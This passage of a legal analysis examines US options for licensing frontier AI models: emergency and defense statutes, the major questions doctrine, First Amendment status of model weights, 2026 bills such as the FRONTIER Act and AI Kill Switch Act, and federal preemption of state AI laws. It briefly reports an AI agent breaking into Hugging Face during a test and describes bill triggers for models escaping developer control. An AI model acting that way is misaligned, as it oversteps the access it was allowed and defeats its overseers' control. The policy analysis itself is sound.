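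IEEPA looks like a better basis for licensing because it expressly lets the President act through "licenses". But the Supreme Court has read the Act more narrowly than President Trump did. In 2025, he relied on his power under the Act to "regulate" importation to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this power does not include tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that tariffs are a form of tax, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and that no earlier President had read the Act to allow them.

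A license to release a model is not a tax, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter. IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger obstacle. When a dentist in Ohio uses a model that runs in Virginia, no foreigner has an obvious interest in the transaction. The government could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have foreign investors, but a shareholder doesn't normally own a company's assets. IEEPA might support a license for foreign users, and the government wouldn't have to call access an export, as it must under export law.

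Even for foreign users, the government would face IEEPA's exception for informational materials in any format. In 2020, Trump tried to use the law against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. He argued that he was regulating business transactions, not videos, but two federal judges blocked his restrictions, in part because the restrictions would have indirectly stopped people from sharing films, photographs and other material the exception protects.

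A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot, which mostly sends its users text. The government has a somewhat better reply than it had with TikTok, because the exception does not cover some material that export law controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. Instructions for a nerve agent, for example, might not be protected. But a license for the whole model would also hold back recipes and homework help, and the judges in the TikTok cases did not let the government restrict harmless material along with the rest.

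### Major questions and the end of *Chevron*

Suppose that in 2027 the Commerce Department issues a rule under the Defense Production Act that bars anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the department approves it. A developer sues, arguing that the Act does not authorize the rule.

Until 2024, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) would have helped the department. It required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, which carries more weight if it is consistent, well reasoned and long held. The department's view would carry little weight if it claimed a licensing power that nobody had noticed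 since 1950.

*Loper Bright* leaves the government one argument, which is that judges are supposed to respect Congress's choice when it expressly gives an official discretion. The allocation power is worded this way, since the President may use it as he considers "necessary or appropriate". But a court would first have to find that approving software releases is a kind of allocation.

The major questions doctrine is an even bigger problem for the rule. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the text. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan, based on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act, to shift electricity generation away from coal. A year later, the Court used it against Biden's plan to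 cancel about $430 billion in student debt.

The licensing rule resembles those cases because it would use a Korean War statute about supplies to give one department control over the main products of an enormous industry. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how courts might treat AI regulation, concluded that this kind of approval requires new legislation under the doctrine.

The government's best reply is that the doctrine shouldn't apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar argument about foreign affairs in his dissent in the tariff case. The justices also disagree about the doctrine itself. Only three of the six in the majority relied on it to strike down the tariffs, while the three liberal justices reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. A government lawyer might hope to win some votes from each side. However, the liberals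 would still look for approval of new products in the text of the Act, which doesn't mention it.

Courts are more likely to uphold more modest measures. They might well uphold Biden's reporting duty, which placed little burden on developers and came much closer to the wording of section 705. The government might also be able to use emergency powers to require a license for foreign access to a model with proven offensive cyber capabilities, as long as the declared emergency concerned attacks from abroad. Neither measure would let the government require approval before a model's release to Americans.

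Congress has not yet passed a licensing law, but it has not voted one down either, so its inaction alone does not put a President in Truman's position in the steel case. However, a President who required licenses while members were still debating who should have that power would find it hard to claim that Congress had already granted it.

### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

A prior restraint is an official act that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterward. Courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

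A license to publish is also a prior restraint, though courts sometimes accept one that has strong safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve every film before a theater could show it. The Supreme Court required such a board to decide within a short, fixed time and, to stop a film, to go to court itself and get a prompt ruling. Mark and Scher expect judges to allow licensing of AI models under a similar approach. They think a law to classify AI research would be much harder to defend, because it would forbid scientists from publishing their own findings and courts would apply something like Stewart's test.

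These rules apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a license. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by 2–1 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion with no firm deadline and no court review. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive. The full court then withdrew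 the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

Other courts gave the government more room:

- In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge in Washington let the department restrict a disk of encryption code even though anyone could export a book with the same code printed in it. A disk is easier to use.
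- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the law was aimed at the program's function.

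Code can therefore be speech and still be regulated. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that targets what software does rather than what it expresses. The government must then show an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule that depends on the opinions expressed in a model's output would face strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, according to Lawfare.

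### Whether model weights are speech

The argument that weights are speech starts with their being information. Developers publish them so that other people can study and change them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle. In *Corley*, the judges did not think a program lost its protection merely because a computer could run it. Weights also result from the many choices developers make about what a model should say.

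The argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody writes the individual numbers or can read them. A programmer can learn an idea by reading Snuffle but would learn almost nothing from a page of weights. People download weights mainly to run the model. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the issue unclear and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. That is sensible advice, because the protections would burden the government fairly little and could keep the whole system from being struck down if judges decide that weights are speech.

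Dean Ball, who has called the current reviews informal licensing, considers the First Amendment issues the most important legal questions in AI. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urged lawyers to look for good test cases and stressed that the technology is a large *language* model. But he has also seen the weakness of this strategy. After the 2024 decision on social media feeds, he noted in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* that almost every justice had doubted whether using AI tools is protected expression, at least in that context.

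A court would most likely take a middle position. It could treat the publication of weights as partly expressive, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program, and then ask whether the license is aimed at a dangerous function. A license that depended on a model's ability to break into computers would have a decent chance of being upheld, but one that let officials refuse a model for any reason would have the same flaw as the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*.

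### Publishing the weights or running a service

A licensing rule would raise different problems for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and for hosted services.

Publishing the weights is closer to publishing a book, so the developer has a stronger claim to free speech, but the government also has a stronger reason to act in advance. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once the weights are public. Punishing the developer later would not remove the copies already made. This is the usual justification for a prior restraint, and a judge accepted it in 1979, when he barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A license for open models could fail for the same reason,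 because a developer in another country might release a comparable model while an American developer waits for approval.

Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. A rule would probably have to rest on a clear statute, define the dangerous capability, and apply only to models that have it.

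A hosted service is easier to regulate, because delaying its release looks more like delaying a clinic's opening than banning a book. But the government has less need to approve it beforehand, since the developer can switch it off if a danger appears. The developer's best free-speech argument concerns the service's answers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, so users could object if officials withheld a service because of the text it produces.

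Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division of AI into "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification that lawmakers borrowed from open source software. A developer might publish the weights but keep the training data secret, or give the weights only to selected researchers. A licensing statute would have to specify which of these counts as a release.

### What a statute could cure

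Congress could solve the problem of authority completely by passing a statute that prohibits anyone from releasing a certain kind of model without a license. That would satisfy the major questions doctrine, and the requirement would not depend on a broad reading of an older law. The statute could also cover American users and open models.

A statute must still comply with the First Amendment, but it can put the government in a much stronger legal position than an executive order. After Trump's emergency order against TikTok failed in court, Congress passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million Americans, a concern unrelated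 to the content of the videos. A licensing law based on evidence about cyberattacks could rely on similar reasoning, though it would affect many more developers and users.

The main bills of 2026 would let a developer release a model without approval, then give the government a way to stop it. This is less restrictive than general licensing.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the bill. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Biden used. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks no later than its release. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic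 risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to that danger in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

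The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it expires after at most 45 days. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within thirty days of the request. At the hearing, he must present his evidence and bears the burden of justifying the order. To continue the restriction with a final order, he must make a written finding that gives facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on a new finding.

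This is a great improvement on the June letter, in which Lutnick gave no explanation and set no end date. The weak point is that judges could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to decide whether the law itself is constitutional. Lutnick's controls on Fable lasted eighteen days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could take a model off the market for just as long and then withdraw the order before any judge had examined his evidence. He could not simply issue another order on the same facts, which limits this kind of abuse but doesn't prevent it.

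The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over such a restriction imposed any other way. But the rule covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. Commerce cited "diversion risks" when it explained why it ended the controls on Fable, and a future Secretary could argue that keeping a model from foreign spies is a different purpose, which export law still allows.

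#### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

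Under the proposed kill switch bill, officials could act only after an incident. One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) also describes a trigger for unintended conduct that causes a certain amount of harm. After an order, the company would have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would check this through audits or inspections (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

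Acting only after an incident gives the government better evidence than a prediction would, but it is too late if a model's first failure is a disaster. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. The bill might not have applied to that breach. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside such tests. A shutdown order would also do little about an open model that thousands of people already run on their own computers.

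#### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

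The draft would have helped Anthropic in June, when Commerce acted against its models without going to a judge, which is a reason to examine it skeptically. But it is also the proposal closest to *Freedman*, because the government would have to go to court before it could stop a release. That requirement would slow the government's response in an emergency. If a model were already helping someone attack hospitals, officials would have to persuade a judge before restricting it, though courts can issue temporary orders within hours.

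| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A court, at the government's request |
| On what evidence | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk |
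| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | A company has 48 hours to seek reconsideration, and the Secretary five days to decide | The court sets them |
| Court review | Final orders only, in the federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | The company can seek review within 60 days | Before the model is blocked |

The deadlines for the AI Kill Switch Act come from a summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation.

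If a court decided that releasing a model is speech, the FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable to challenge than Anthropic's draft, because it lets an official stop a release and leaves it to the developer to sue. The government could reply that the bill is meant to prevent mass casualties, not to restrict ideas. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for a permit system that had nothing to do with content. This argument is probably enough to save the final orders. The provisional orders would be easier to defend if Congress let a judge review them within a few days.

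#### The Senate bill and the prospects in Congress

The proposal closest to a license is S. 2938, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would create a program in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers could not deploy a covered system without taking part. They would have to give the department the information it requests, but they would not have to pass a test.

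None of these proposals had become law by late November. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19 but has not published the text. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take office in January. He will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls, so the bill may have a better chance next year. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

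Support from both parties has not been enough so far. As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote that month, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of the companies' products. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Unless Trump changes his mind, a licensing law would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

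## Whether an executive order can displace state AI laws

While Congress has debated bills on frontier models, states have passed their own AI laws. Trump wants one national standard, and some members of Congress have proposed bills that would override the states. In the meantime, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025, to counter state laws. In the order (Federal Register, 2025), he argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders.

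Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. A President can't preempt state laws just by signing an order, so Trump told his officials to oppose state AI laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency proceedings.

### Where preemption comes from

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, treaties and federal laws above state law, but it doesn't mention executive orders. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers. The Court wrote that the clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

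Congress can preempt state law in several ways:

- It can do so expressly. Since 1978, a federal statute has barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
- It can pass a law that conflicts with a state's, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.
- It can regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, as it has with the radiation safety of nuclear plants.

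An agency's rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. A President acting alone has much less power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Texas did not have to comply with a memorandum from George W. Bush telling state courts to reconsider the case of a Mexican prisoner on death row. Bush issued it because an international court had found a violation of the prisoner's treaty rights. The Court held that Congress had not made the international judgment binding in American courts and that Bush could not do so himself.

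One precedent that helps the government is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because the law interfered with the President's way of settling Holocaust-era insurance claims. Trump describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries, so his lawyers might argue that state AI laws also interfere with foreign policy. But *Garamendi* involved signed agreements with foreign governments, which Presidents had used to settle claims for two centuries, and a preference for light regulation at home has no comparable basis.

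Trump's order does not declare any state law void, so signing it did not change developers' duties under state law. He told officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

### What Trump told each agency to do

| Tool | Deadline | Where its legal force would come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | A court ruling against the state |
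| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | None of its own |
| Conditions on broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | The statute that created the broadband program |
| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | The statute behind each grant |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Communications law, if it covers AI models |
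| Draft legislation | None | A vote in Congress |

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, a day before the deadline. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the group the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. Its members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's leadership. The department has since sided with Elon Musk's xAI in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department created a second group in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI.

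Commerce's list had to include at least the state laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Listing a law doesn't invalidate it. But the broadband condition applies only to states with listed laws, and the FCC's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list, so any delay at Commerce delays both. The task force can sue without waiting for the list.

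The administration also moved against state laws outside court. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July proposal from the administration named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed the law.

### Grant conditions and how a state could challenge them

Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the program's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after paying for networks. Other agencies must consider whether they can give grants only to states that don't pass a conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while they receive the grant.

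Congress may attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But a condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant, and not pressure a state so much that it has no real choice.

Trump seems to have anticipated an argument about the grant's purpose, because he told Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband. A state rule on hiring software, for example, seems unlikely to interfere with laying cable. Commerce could answer that the leftover money isn't for laying cable, and that people need fast connections partly to use AI.

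The government has more trouble showing that the executive branch may set the condition itself. Congress wrote the condition in *Dole*, and Trump lost the sanctuary cities case, *San Francisco v. Trump*, because Congress had not authorized him to withhold the money. Commerce could cite its power under the broadband statute to approve further uses of the money that serve the program's goals, but approving how a state spends a grant is different from telling it which unrelated laws to repeal. The government has a better case with discretionary grants, where an agency chooses among applicants, though each condition still needs some basis in the statute behind the grant.

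A state that sued over the executive order itself would struggle to show harm, because the order only instructs federal officials and takes no money from anyone. Its case would be much stronger once an agency denied it a grant or demanded a promise not to enforce its law. States readily sue over such actions. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*, a list of suits by state attorneys general against the administration, includes an October 2026 petition in which California seeks to stop a federal agency from overriding its law on waste from propane cylinders.

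### The Colorado case

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024. It covered AI that companies use in important decisions about people, such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required developers and the companies that deploy their systems to disclose certain information and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026.

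xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on April 9, 2026. It relied on the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection, according to the National Law Review. Its main complaint was that developers would have to redesign their models to express views the state prefers.

On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation. The only ground the Justice Department (2026) announced was that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal.

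The department began its campaign without the two grounds Trump had named first, interstate commerce and preemption by federal regulations. One likely reason is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private equal protection suit about race or sex if the case is of general public importance. No similar statute exists for the other grounds.

The two sides then agreed to pause the case. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement in the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026):

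- Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling.
- The pause also covers any law that amended or replaced SB 24-205 during the same legislative session.
- xAI has to file its request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under whichever law is then in force.

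The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes this as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. But the judge's order does not limit the pause to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law at all until the ruling.

On May 14, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The attorney general's office scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the suspension was still in place in early October. No judge had ruled on the merits by then, because xAI did not yet have to file its request. Unless the court moves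 very quickly after Colorado finishes its rules, the state will be unable to enforce the new law for at least the first few weeks after it takes effect.

The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators to repeal the law without being the main cause. They acted less than three weeks after the Justice Department got involved, but they had already postponed the law once, and the April agreement anticipated a replacement. Trump's order contributed by bringing the federal government into the case, as did Colorado's own agreement to wait.

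### Whether preventing disparities violates equal protection

The Justice Department objected to two parts of SB 24-205. One made companies responsible for disparate impact even when it was unintentional, as when a system produces worse results for one race or sex without being designed to. The other exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

1. A state may almost never treat people differently because of race. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it ended race-conscious college admissions. Colorado has little room to dispute it.

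2. Developers cannot prevent disparities without considering race. Suppose a lending model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. A developer that fears a lawsuit might adjust the scores until the gap closes, and some applicants would then lose a loan because of their race. Colorado can answer that a developer has other ways to comply. It could test the model, find that an applicant's postal code lowers many scores without predicting repayment, and remove it for everyone.

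3. The state is responsible for the adjustments. The government would say that a state can't order companies to do what it may not do itself. But federal law has made employers answer for unintended disparities since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and the Supreme Court accepted similar liability in housing in 2015. The Court warned then that such rules must not push anyone toward quotas, so the government could still win if it showed that Colorado's law had that effect.

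4. The diversity exemption reveals a preference for some kinds of discrimination. Colorado might reply that it merely left diversity programs to other civil rights laws. That is a weak reply, because the state exempted discrimination with one purpose and prohibited it for others.

The argument is therefore fairly strong against the exemption and weaker against the rest of the law. A judge could strike down only the exemption. Lower courts would be reluctant to rule that every duty to prevent disparities is unconstitutional, because that would also endanger the federal laws on jobs and housing. Because Colorado has repealed SB 24-205, the department now has to show that the replacement has the same defects.

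### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

Developers usually train one model and sell it everywhere. If California requires a change, users in Ohio get the changed model too, so opponents of state AI laws argue that California is in effect legislating for Ohio.

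The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices refused to adopt that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many ordinary state laws affect people in other states, and that the main purpose of the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine is to prevent protectionism.

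AI companies can still make a few narrower arguments. A law that favored developers based in the state would almost certainly fail. So might one that directly regulated a sale between a developer in Texas and a customer in Florida. Courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In the pork case, six justices wanted to keep this test for neutral laws, and four would have let the producers try to prove their case under it.

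A developer's strongest evidence under *Pike* would be that it can't comply with two states' laws at once. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones. Drivers would have had to change mudguards when traveling between the two states, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule. An AI developer would face the same problem if one state required an adjustment to a model's answers that another state prohibited. Having to publish slightly different reports in several states would be weaker evidence, because doing so is inconvenient but possible.

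Trump's point about start-ups is nevertheless reasonable. A small company may not be able to afford lawyers in every state, whereas Google can. That is a good reason for Congress to set a national standard, but a much weaker reason for a judge to strike down a state law, particularly since the Supreme Court has left most such trade-offs to legislators.

### Whether existing federal law already conflicts

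Congress has passed no general AI law that a state could contradict, so the administration has to look for a conflict in older statutes.

Trump asked the FTC to explain when its law against deceptive practices preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The reasoning is that a false answer deceives the user, so a state that requires false answers is ordering the developer to break federal law. This argument would be quite good against a state law that really did require false answers, such as one that made chatbots give wrong crime statistics, because a developer could not obey both laws.

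The Colorado law that Trump used as his example has no apparent requirement of this kind. It required reasonable care against discrimination, and he wrote only that it "may even" force false results. A loan score is also a prediction rather than a statement of fact, so changing the formula doesn't necessarily make it untrue. Under FTC law, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. A developer could often avoid misleading users by telling them about the adjustment.

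A policy statement is a weak way to preempt state law because it describes how an agency interprets the law and does not bind the public. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company relied on a Food and Drug Administration statement that federal labeling rules preempted lawsuits in state courts. The Supreme Court gave the statement no weight, partly because the agency had never let the states comment on it. After *Loper Bright*, judges would also interpret the FTC Act themselves.

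The FCC would have an even harder time preempting state laws. Trump asked its chairman to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. But the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, such as phone service and broadcasting, and a language model provides neither. The agency tried something similar after it gave up most of its authority over broadband in 2017, when it sought to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules. The D.C. Circuit rejected that attempt in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) because the agency cannot preempt the states in an area it has no power to regulate. The FCC could argue that people reach chatbots over communications networks, but that argument would let it regulate almost everything on the internet.

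### Compelled speech and xAI's suit against California

Free speech challenges are a more serious threat to state laws because they don't require Congress to act. A state regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish something.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system that is available to Californians. The legislature listed twelve topics, including:

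- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the approximate number of data points;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether it used synthetic data, which computers generate.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* summarizes the company's arguments: California is forcing it to speak, is doing so because of the company's viewpoints, and is destroying valuable trade secrets. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, also considers the law too vague to follow.

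The outcome depends heavily on which legal standard the court uses. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three candidates:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a state dictates the content of speech. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
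- **The *Zauderer* test** is the easiest to pass. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome.

On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. A hospital, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI suspected that California wanted to influence its models' opinions, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. xAI had quoted a remark about biased data, but it came from a labor group that supported the bill. Bernal was also unconvinced that the law was vague, since xAI had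 no trouble using the word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

California's victory was narrow. Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test once both sides had more evidence. California may eventually have to show that ordinary customers find the summaries somewhat useful.

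xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which has been skeptical of disclosure laws lately. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. It also blocked one that made online services assess the risks their products pose to children. In both cases it applied strict scrutiny, because the companies had to give opinions on contested subjects. AB 2013 mostly asks for facts, which makes it easier to defend.

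The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues, in response to xAI, that free speech law should favor rules that give the public accurate information about products. The Institute's brief asks the Ninth Circuit to give governments substantial leeway to pass such rules. That fits the original reason for protecting commercial speech, which was to help consumers. xAI has a real interest in protecting its trade secrets, but a general description of a dataset reveals much less to a competitor than the dataset itself.

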